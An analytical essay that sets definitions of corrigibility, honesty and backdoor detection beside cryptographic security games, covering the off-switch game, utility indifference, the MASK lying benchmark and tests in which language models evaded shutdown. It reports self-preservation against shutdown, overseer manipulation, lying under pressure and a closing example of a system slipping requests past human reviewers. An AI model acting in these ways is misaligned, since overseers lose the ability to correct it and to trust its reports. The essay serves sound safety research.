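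ARC doubts that the strategy would transfer to AI systems, even though a large ε would make the bad behaviour appear during training, where developers could train it away. A deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, not at random, and retraining a model from scratch could produce another deceptive one. ARC concludes that the defence seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

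ARC also proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to polynomial time can't always detect the backdoor. In that proof, a defender with the attacker's secret key could detect it easily, so ARC suggests giving the defender information about how the model was trained. Another proposal would let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. That would be closer to the original worry, but someone would have to find a condition that represents a system's reasoning about its situation.

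### The AIOracle framework

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) tried to define security for AI systems in general. Their syntax, called an AIOracle, covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. In each round of learning, one algorithm collects data and another uses it to update the model. After the last round, an inference algorithm takes the model, a user's prompt and a context (such as retrieved documents) and returns a result.

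The predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. If someone asks what their next meeting is, the answer "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless, so φ is false.

In the completeness game, nobody interferes with training. An efficient algorithm that hasn't received the model chooses a prompt and context. The system is p-complete if, for every such algorithm, the result satisfies φ with probability at least p.

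The security game gives the choice to an adversary A. A list of permissions determines whether A may also see the model, alter training data, choose the context or query the model before choosing its prompt. A wins if φ is false, unless a second predicate, ψ, classifies the win as trivial. One trivial win is to train the model to say that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. The advantage is

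Adv(A) = Pr[A wins] − (1 − p).

The subtraction removes failures that would happen without an attack. If p = 0.95 and A gets a bad result 30 percent of the time, its advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. But if p = 0, no adversary has a positive advantage, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly secure. The security definition is therefore useful only for a system that also has a high p.

Villa and colleagues proved that a "creative" system, which proposes results, can be combined with a "boring" one, which accepts or rejects them. If the two are complete with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combination is complete with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, so two systems at 0.95 give at least 0.90. A similar bound holds for security. In *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch summarises another result as showing that black-box filters alone can't achieve alignment.

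Another result concerns the privacy of training data. In an existing privacy game, the adversary chooses all but one of n training examples and two candidates for the last. A model is trained with one of the candidates, and the adversary examines the model and guesses which candidate was used. Suppose no adversary guesses correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε.

Now train a classifier on n pictures of cats and dogs, and swap the labels one picture at a time. Each swap can change the chance of any given answer to a new picture by at most 2ε. Once all the labels are swapped, a classifier that was right with probability p should give the original answer with probability only 1 − p. So 2p − 1 is at most 2nε, which means that

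p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

If ε is negligible, the classifier hardly does better than a coin flip. Villa and colleagues conclude that existing approaches to the confidentiality of training data conflict with completeness, but their proof shows a conflict only when the privacy loss per example is much smaller than 1/n. With 1,000 pictures, ε = 0.0001 limits accuracy to 60 percent, but ε = 0.0005 imposes no limit. Differential privacy already avoids requiring a loss that small.

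The framework's main weakness is φ, which Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement. A summary of the work from Microsoft says that correctness, usefulness and user satisfaction "are not algorithmically definable". Two people could therefore play the game, see the same result and disagree about who won. With a narrower φ, such as "the result doesn't contain the user's password", anyone could check the winner, but the game would no longer define helpfulness or harmlessness.

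### Helping one person without helping another

Even a computable φ might impose incompatible requirements. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) gives an example involving Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim, it listed tactics to watch for, which a bully could also use.

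Researchers modelled a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker in which an AI system gives advice. The attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. They proved that three conditions can't all hold.

- **Maximal helpfulness.** The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker compute his.
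- **No situational awareness.** The AI system can't tell the two apart, so both get the same advice.

For example, suppose a guard can protect only one of two buildings at a time. An attack does 2 units of damage if the north building is unguarded, 1 unit if the south building is unguarded, and none if the target is guarded. The guard should protect the north building two-thirds of the time. An attacker who learns this can work out which attacks are worth making, then find his own best mix by solving one equation. If he attacks north with probability q, the expected damage is 1 − q when the guard is north and 2q when she is south. These are equal at q = 1/3. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones to use, and the attacker can work that out from the defender's strategy.

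"Harmful" has a limited meaning here, because the attacker gains from reading the advice only against guards who don't follow it. A guard who follows it loses 2/3 on average whatever the attacker does.

The conflict also doesn't arise in every game. In another of the paper's games, the AI system has facts that the players lack. Publishing all of them leaves the defender's expected payoff at 1/2, but publishing only some raises it to 3/4. As with other impossibility proofs, one can also give up a condition. Companies already give up the third condition when they release powerful models only to screened customers, and encrypting advice with the defender's public key would have the same effect. A chatbot could ask questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would, but attackers might learn to imitate victims.

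### What the definitions have in common

| | Syntax | Adversary | Adversary wins if | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving models | a model answers, then responds to a fixed verifier | any prover | the verifier accepts a wrong answer | probability at most s on every input |
| Prover-estimator debate | two debaters and a judge split a question into parts | a dishonest debater | the judge accepts a wrong answer | honest play succeeds on stable problems |
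| Undetectable watermarks | key generator, text generator, detector | an efficient algorithm without the key | it tells watermarked text from ordinary text | negligible advantage |
| ARC's backdoor game | two functions and a trigger | an attacker who doesn't choose the trigger | the defender can't tell the two cases apart | an unlimited defender wins if ε is small compared with 1/d |
| AIOracle | rounds of learning, then inference | an efficient algorithm with listed permissions | φ is false and the win isn't trivial | advantage at most a chosen ε |
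| Public advice | advice that two opponents can read | an attacker who can solve linear equations | he can always compute his best strategy | none if the advice is maximally helpful |

The definitions that work best have a winning condition that someone can check. A verifier can check a claimed greatest common divisor by arithmetic, and in the watermark and backdoor games the challenger knows which of two cases it set up. AIOracle has a complete game and a composition theorem, but nobody can measure an adversary's advantage against a real chatbot because nobody can compute φ.

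These definitions also all describe properties of inputs and outputs. Amit and colleagues' verifier accepts any correct proof, whatever the model's reason for producing it. This is a strength when one only needs the right answer, but a weakness when the worry is about the model's reason. A model that cooperates because of its values and one that is waiting for an opportunity may give identical answers to every input that anyone tries. ARC wrote that the real difference between the two lies in the model's internal reasoning, but found this hard to formalise and used a random trigger instead.

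## Definitions of corrigibility and the counterexamples to them

Most formal work on corrigibility concerns whether an AI system will let people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses this case because shutdown is a crude form of correction that is simple enough to model. The researchers didn't expect real systems to have a literal shutdown button.

### A button and a utility function

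The agent takes whatever action has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how well an outcome meets its goals. The programmers supply one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function that meets five requirements.

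1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent's expected utility is 7. If disabling the button lowers its utility by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, so it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 by leaving the button alone and 20 by pressing it. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers would press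 it. Setting the shutdown utility to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term:

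f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

### What the compensation neglects

Soares and colleagues found that this agent is indifferent to whether its shutdown works. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and software that obeys stop commands takes slightly more effort to write. The agent would then write software that ignores stop commands, which would be a disaster when someone tried to stop the machines.

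| | Obedient machines | Disobedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
| U_S if someone does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if someone presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent builds the disobedient machines to gain 0.01. However bad the disaster is, the compensation grows to cover it.

The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to get 5 on average. It can instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button then implies that the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

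Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about the button might fix the second problem. The first seemed harder to fix, because requirement 5 conflicts with requirement 4. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button won't give up any U_N to keep the button working.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference, which evaluates each action twice, as if someone outside had set the button first to "not pressed" and then to "pressed". With equal weights, the obedient machines are worth 10 + 0 and the disobedient ones 10.01 − 1,000, so the agent builds the obedient ones. The agent also no longer gains from using the arm, because setting the button doesn't change the coin's chance of landing heads.

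*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a counterexample to both kinds of indifference. The agent can manipulate its overseer, which slightly increases its task reward but sometimes keeps the overseer from requesting a needed shutdown. An indifferent agent has no incentive to influence the request or to protect it, so it manipulates the overseer for the extra reward.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that chooses its actions in an imagined world designed to differ from the real one, then performs them in the real world. The design removes the agent's direct incentive to resist its stop button, but Holtman noted that an indirect one can remain. For example, an agent with the goal of making paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and the threat works better if the agent has already blocked the button.

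### Deference from uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the agent a different goal. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. It has planned an action worth U to the person, and it can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to switch it off or let it go ahead.

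Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. Here Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

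If the person chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets only 9 by waiting, so it disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't always consider this a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, a robot so uncertain that it waits too often to be useful.

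Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty robot doesn't know which case it is in, but it prefers the risky action in both, so it ignores any instruction, including an order to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in all the others.

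Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that won't take it, which yields an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the order works if it can, and the losses then return. The off-switch theorem remains true, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct. Carey objects that people most need a shutdown button when such assumptions have failed. He would rather rely on one small, verified component than on an entire reward function.

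*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has a counterexample in which nobody makes a mistake. A person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which of two versions of the operating system the computer runs, and only the robot knows which of two kinds of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | 3 | −1 |
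| Modern code | −5 | 5 |

If the robot always asks before running the code, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running it has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average is then 1. The robot can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which has an average payoff of 1. When the robot asks, the person knows the code is modern and agrees only on version 2.0, so the average payoff for modern code is 2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75. Both players are rational and want the same outcome, but under the best plan the robot runs the code without asking half the time.

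### A causal definition

Carey and Everitt defined shutdown instructability, a property of how an agent behaves with a particular person. In their model, the agent acts, the person may request a shutdown, and the agent then either shuts down or doesn't. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

- **Obedience.** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that the agent must obey even if someone imposes a request that the person would not otherwise have made.
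- **Vigilance.** The person always requests a shutdown when, given what they know, they can expect to be better off with one. The agent has to act in a way that keeps this true, so it can't hide its plans or trick the person.
- **Caution.** An immediate shutdown would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt proved that the person's expected utility is never negative with a shutdown-instructable agent. They also compared the definition with two others, as cryptographers had done with indistinguishability and non-malleability. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the person needs it to, whether or not they ask. Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. Their counterexample is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the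 wrong instruction, works out what the user wants, and does the opposite of what the user said. It shuts down when it should, but it would still disobey the user if they came to care only about being obeyed.

An agent that passes that last test is non-obstructive, meaning that if the person's wishes changed, they would still do better with the agent than with an immediate shutdown. Carey and Everitt proved that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the change doesn't make the person less vigilant.

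"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" describes a case of manipulation that its definition of shutdown instructability doesn't rule out. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because the good outweighs the harm, so the agent can be shutdown instructable. But it wouldn't meet Soares and colleagues' informal account of corrigibility, which rules out manipulation.

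Carey and Everitt needed strong assumptions to guarantee that earlier methods meet the definition. Their own algorithm simply imposes the three conditions as constraints, but applying it directly requires knowing the person's true utility function. They point out that anyone who knew this function could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need to give instructions.

### Agents with fewer preferences

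*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the first of Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems about when agents resist or seek shutdown. The theorem rests on six assumptions about an agent's choices, including that its preferences are transitive and that it cares about the results of tampering with the shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent tries to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects while running, and tries to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects afterward. For example, if running is worth 5 and shutdown is worth 3, reducing the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the agent's expected utility from 4 to 4.8. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

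Thornley's solution is an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths. In a factory, such an agent prefers making 4 parts to making 3 before a noon shutdown, and 11 to 10 before an evening shutdown. It has no preference between any history that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening.

Thornley's agent lacks a preference between 3 parts by noon and 10 by evening, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would prefer 4 by noon to 10 by evening, so a small change in its prospects would give it a reason to press the button, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference. He and his colleagues trained small agents in grid worlds, reducing the reward for a history's length each time an agent chose that length again. The agents learned to vary the length while still working efficiently. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown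 problem impose a high "safety tax" in reduced performance, and that one could instead reject the assumption about tampering.

Other proposals change the original five requirements. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, drops the third requirement and makes shutdown the system's goal, so a system that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein replies that a system with access to its own off button will press it instead.

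Max Harms drops the task goal in requirement 5 and makes corrigibility the agent's only goal. His agent treats itself as a flawed tool and tries to empower the people in charge to correct it, and it does other work because they ask. In 2024 he proposed measuring this by how much better people's values are satisfied when they act on those values than when they act on different ones. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the agent serves whatever they order. They always get the right drink if they order what they want, and get it half the time if they order at random. The difference is one half. If the agent always serves tea, the order has no effect and the difference is zero. Harms called the formal version "faux" corrigibility. The measure also seems to reward an agent for gathering resources on people's behalf, because their orders then have larger effects.

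### Ranked goals

Soares and colleagues advised against adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent would search for harmful actions that the penalties didn't cover. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposed a similar approach, but with strict priorities. Its agent has five utility functions that reward it, in order of importance, for waiting for the person's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task.

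The weights on these functions are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can justify bypassing the person. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting loses 2 × 73 = 146 on the first function. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on truthfulness, low impact and the task.

Nayebi proved that, in a single round of an off-switch game, this agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell no lies. He extended the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent has learned its utility functions imperfectly, its probability of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors. But the single-round theorem requires the learned functions to be close to the true ones for every possible history, and a good average score on test data wouldn't establish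 that.

An agent could also exploit the truthfulness function by telling its overseer only reassuring truths, because the function gives the maximum score to any set of true statements. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer will still switch the agent off when necessary. Carey and Everitt had made the agent responsible for ensuring this.

Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Such an agent might run some program and disable its switch when the program finishes. Predicting whether it will disable the switch requires knowing whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

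The result is not specific to corrigibility, because the same argument applies to almost any question about what an arbitrary program will do, such as whether an encryption program will ever print its key. Cryptographers avoid the problem by proving theorems about schemes they designed themselves. Nayebi shows that checking also becomes feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps.

### Comparison with cryptographic practice

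Cryptographers moved from chosen-plaintext to chosen-ciphertext attacks by giving the adversary more access, without changing the syntax of encryption. Corrigibility researchers have mostly kept the same list of requirements and changed the syntax instead.

| | What the definition judges | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | a utility function | presses the button with a probability that depends on the agent's action |
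| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | a robot's incentive to wait, given its beliefs | decides whether to allow the action, perhaps with errors |
| Carey and Everitt | a policy, together with a particular person | requests a shutdown whenever one is needed |
| Thornley | preferences between uncertain outcomes | presses the button with a probability the agent can influence |
| Nayebi | a policy that maximises five ranked utility functions | allows the action or switches the agent off |

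*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots, and removing one robot reduces the game to the original. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

Few papers prove that one definition of corrigibility implies another or give a counterexample that separates two. Carey and Everitt did this most thoroughly. Nayebi added that corrigibility and benefit are independent, because an agent can defer to a person and leave them worse off, or help them without deferring.

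Researchers have quickly published counterexamples, often to their own proposals, as Soares and colleagues did. But they don't always agree on what counts as a break. The robot that runs legacy code without asking violates a rule that it must always defer, yet it does what is best for the person. A cryptographer would probably define deferring and doing what is best for the person separately, then ask how the two definitions relate.

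Most of these definitions also have no adversary who chooses the worst case and no equivalent of advantage. Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance with probability exactly 1, so an agent that fails once in a billion requests violates the definition just as one that never obeys does. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure is closer to concrete security.

### Tests on trained models

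Researchers have mostly studied these definitions on paper or in toy worlds, and tests on large language models have developed separately. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

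Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Some of the original resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, much as an adversary can win a badly written security game without revealing any weakness in the scheme. The test also resembles only the obedience condition, since it doesn't check whether a model would keep its overseer informed or build obedient helpers.

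*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes this kind of test harder to anticipate by inserting shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks. Testers can then keep using new scenarios instead of a fixed set that may leak into a model's training data.

### Whether a definition would help with training

One objection to this formal work is that developers don't write a language model's utility function. They reward examples of good behaviour, and the resulting model may not maximise anything. Paul Christiano has argued that such training could be enough, because a roughly corrigible system would help people correct its remaining faults, so further training could keep making it more corrigible. If he is right, developers might make a model corrigible without defining corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that no result settles whether he is right.

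Carey and Everitt reply that a definition specifies what training methods have to achieve. For example, developers could use debate or tools that read a model's activations to keep overseers vigilant, and use the definition to decide what to measure. Christiano's argument also depends on a measure of corrigibility, because without one nobody could tell whether training was making a system more corrigible or only teaching it to look obedient.

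This reply is more convincing for testing than for training, because testers can get an idea for an attack from a definition even if nobody knows how to train a model that meets it. Following the construction-machine example, a tester could ask a model to write a helper program, make it slightly easier to leave out the stop command, and see whether the model leaves it out.

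## Whether deception and honesty can be defined in the same way

Definitions of corrigibility depend on honesty, because an overseer deceived by a system won't know when to correct it. Philosophers were arguing about what counts as a lie long before anyone defined secure encryption, and their method looks similar to that of cryptographers. One proposes a definition, another finds a case it gets wrong, and someone revises it.

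### Definitions of lying and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement may happen to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards search the cemetery and find him.

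People can also deceive without lying. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary went on a date with him the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Philosophers call this a palter. The definition of deception in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* covers palters, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion. Anthropic's definition, which counts selective emphasis as deception, is closer to Ellin's than to the traditional definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another dispute over whether deceiving people requires giving them a false belief or whether keeping a true one from them is enough.

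Other cases led philosophers to change the traditional definition of lying. A crime boss who secretly suspects a henchman of being an informant tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, only to believe that the boss does. Some philosophers therefore extended the definition to cover false beliefs about what the speaker thinks. Others extended it to cover deceiving people the speaker isn't addressing, as when two criminals who know that the FBI is listening mention a false pick-up time on the phone. A frightened witness may also give false testimony without wanting anyone to believe it. Many philosophers consider this a lie and no longer require any intention to deceive. The encyclopedia distinguishes at least nine definitions among philosophers who still require that intention.

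### Why the counterexamples haven't converged

Cryptographers' counterexamples often led to a definition that most of the field accepted, such as IND-CCA2, partly because cryptographers agreed about what the counterexamples showed. For example, when Lipton found that Alice could recognise squares in Bob's shuffled deck, it was clear that she had learned something about the cards.

Philosophers often disagree about whether a particular statement is a lie. Kant imagined a thief who grabs a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money, and the man says he has none. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that this isn't a lie, because the man knows that the thief has no good reason to expect the truth. Charles Fried holds that it is. We can't use the example to choose between their definitions, because each definition gives the answer its supporters expect.

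Philosophers are also trying to find the meaning of a word people already use. Cryptographers could keep both indistinguishability and non-malleability, and prove how they were related, without deciding which one was "really" security. Lies, palters (true statements meant to mislead) and polite untruths could have separate definitions in the same way, but much of the philosophical dispute is about which cases count as lies. *Lying and Deception* considers the suggestion that, even if some lies involve no intention to deceive, the traditional definition, which requires that intention, might still capture the kind philosophers mainly care about. Accepting this would change the question, because the definition would no longer have to cover everything people call a lie.

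A definition is easier to settle on when it has a specific use. A California court convicted a prospective juror of perjury because he stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. The state's evidence code defined a statement to include conduct intended as a substitute for words, so the court didn't need a general theory of whether silence can be a lie. AI developers could likewise define the particular kinds of dishonesty they want to prevent. They might still end up with several definitions, as cryptographers did for key exchange.

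### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) adopted a version of the traditional definition of lying for language models, under which a model lies if it makes a statement S that differs from its belief B, intending the receiver to believe S. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). For each one, people wrote a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user otherwise. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to defend a false statement it has already made.

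1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In separate conversations, the testers ask it about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares them.

When the facts are in the prompt, the testers skip the second step and assume the model believes them. In a sample of 150 examples, the automated result agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

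Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6 percent, the highest rate. But when the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1 percent of the prompts.

The researchers didn't test for intent. They chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and assumed the intent to mislead. As a check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 percent of the cases classed as clearly honest or dishonest. This shows that the model could usually recognise the false statements, but not that it had made them to mislead anyone.

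Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but had lower honesty scores. The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and examples in which the model has no belief also raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest score in the published results, 86.9 percent. It lied in 13.1 percent of examples but was openly honest in only 13.9 percent. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples in which a model had no belief, the link between size and dishonesty weakened but didn't disappear.

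Scores for models from 2025 vary widely on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 percent with extended reasoning, while Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6 percent. Scale Labs says that evasion or lack of belief accounts for roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses, so even a score of 95 percent may include many answers that weren't openly honest. The prompts were written to defeat seven older models, so they may be less effective against newer ones.

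*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, reports tests of seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern between size and honesty, but two were much more honest than expected for their size. The preview doesn't name those two or give their scores, so this is weak evidence that the pattern has changed.

### An honesty game and three ways around it

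MASK uses a fixed list of prompts, whereas a cryptographic definition covers every efficient adversary. The following game illustrates how one might turn the benchmark into such a definition.

1. The adversary chooses a yes-or-no question and a context, such as a job description or an order from a manager.
2. The game asks the model the question three times without the context. If the model gives the same definite answer each time, the game records it as the neutral answer.
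3. The game asks the question again with the context.
4. The adversary wins if the model now gives the opposite answer.

Models vary their answers at random, so the advantage should exclude contradictions that would happen anyway:

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins] − Pr[A wins with an empty context].

If the model contradicts itself 44 percent of the time with the context and 4 percent without it, the advantage is 0.40. The adversary could win trivially by supplying new evidence that changes the model's beliefs, or by asking for fiction. Ren and colleagues removed such prompts from MASK, and the game would have to forbid them too.

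Even with that rule, dishonest models can pass. Suppose a car's engine passed an inspection last month and failed one last week. A buyer asks a model acting as the seller whether the engine is sound, and the model replies that the engine passed an inspection last month. This doesn't contradict the neutral answer, "no", so the adversary doesn't win. In the terms used for the failures of authenticated encryption, the game has a missing goal, because its winning condition doesn't depend on what the buyer comes to believe.

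A second model lies with or without the context. The censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied came close, since they denied facts in response to plain questions. The adversary lacks a capability here, because it controls only one of the two conditions the game compares.

A third model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time when nobody presses it, but always says "yes" to please a manager. The game usually yields no neutral answer for this model, so the adversary does not win. But some philosophers would call the model a liar because it asserts something without qualification when it has no view. The syntax is wrong because it represents a belief as a single yes or no and so cannot express uncertainty.

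A revised game can address all three problems. The adversary chooses a question, a set of facts and two instructions that add no facts. The model receives the facts and answers many times under each instruction. A fixed listener, which doesn't see the facts, reads each reply and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Let p be its estimate before it reads anything, and let u₀ and u₁ be its average estimates after replies under the two instructions. The advantage is

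|u₁ − u₀| − |p − u₀|,

or zero if this is negative. It measures how much further the second set of replies leaves the listener from u₀ than silence would have.

In the car example, suppose the listener's initial estimate p is 0.5. When instructed to inform the buyer, the model mentions the failed inspection and the estimate falls to 0.1. When instructed to sell the car, it mentions only the earlier pass and the estimate rises to 0.8. The advantage is (0.8 − 0.1) − (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.3. If the model had refused to answer under the second instruction, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5 and the advantage would have been zero. For the uncertain model, u₀ is 0.5, so if its confident "yes" raises the estimate to 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. The adversary can also expose a censored model if it finds any instruction that brings out the facts.

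A model that always refuses passes because an adversary has no advantage against it, so developers would need a separate requirement that the model be useful. An adversary's win shows only that the model led the listener to different conclusions from the same facts, not which reply, if either, matched the model's belief. A model that tells the same lie under every instruction also passes. To detect the lie, developers would have to find out what the model believes, which raises the problem of checking an extracted belief.

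The adversary can also win against a model that did nothing dishonest. Suppose the adversary asks for a full answer and then for a one-sentence answer. The short answer may be accurate and still mislead a listener who has a mistaken idea about engines. Excluding that win seems to require a test of the model's intention, which MASK also lacks. The result depends on the listener too, since a mechanic might see through a reply that fools most buyers.

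### Deep deceptiveness

Nate Soares, who led the 2015 paper on corrigibility, argues that training a model to avoid deceptive thoughts may fail even if the training works on every such thought. The model can still deceive people by combining ways of thinking that are each useful and harmless on their own, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness.

In his example, an AI system sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to stop any line of thought that resembles deception. The system notices that long instructions cause delays, which happen because people review them. Whenever it starts to think about avoiding review, it stops. A general routine for getting past obstacles translates the problem into an abstract graph, in which the reviewers are nodes. A search of the graph finds that the delays are shorter if the system waits for a certain weekday and sends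 a dozen small requests first. The system gets its instructions past the reviewers without having a thought that it was trained to stop.

Soares thinks this is hard to prevent because deceiving the operators really would help the system achieve its goal, and a good problem-solver tends to discover useful facts. Training the system never to look at a problem in a new way would make it much less capable. He suggests either building a system whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or understanding the system's thinking well enough to notice when harmless parts combine in a harmful way.

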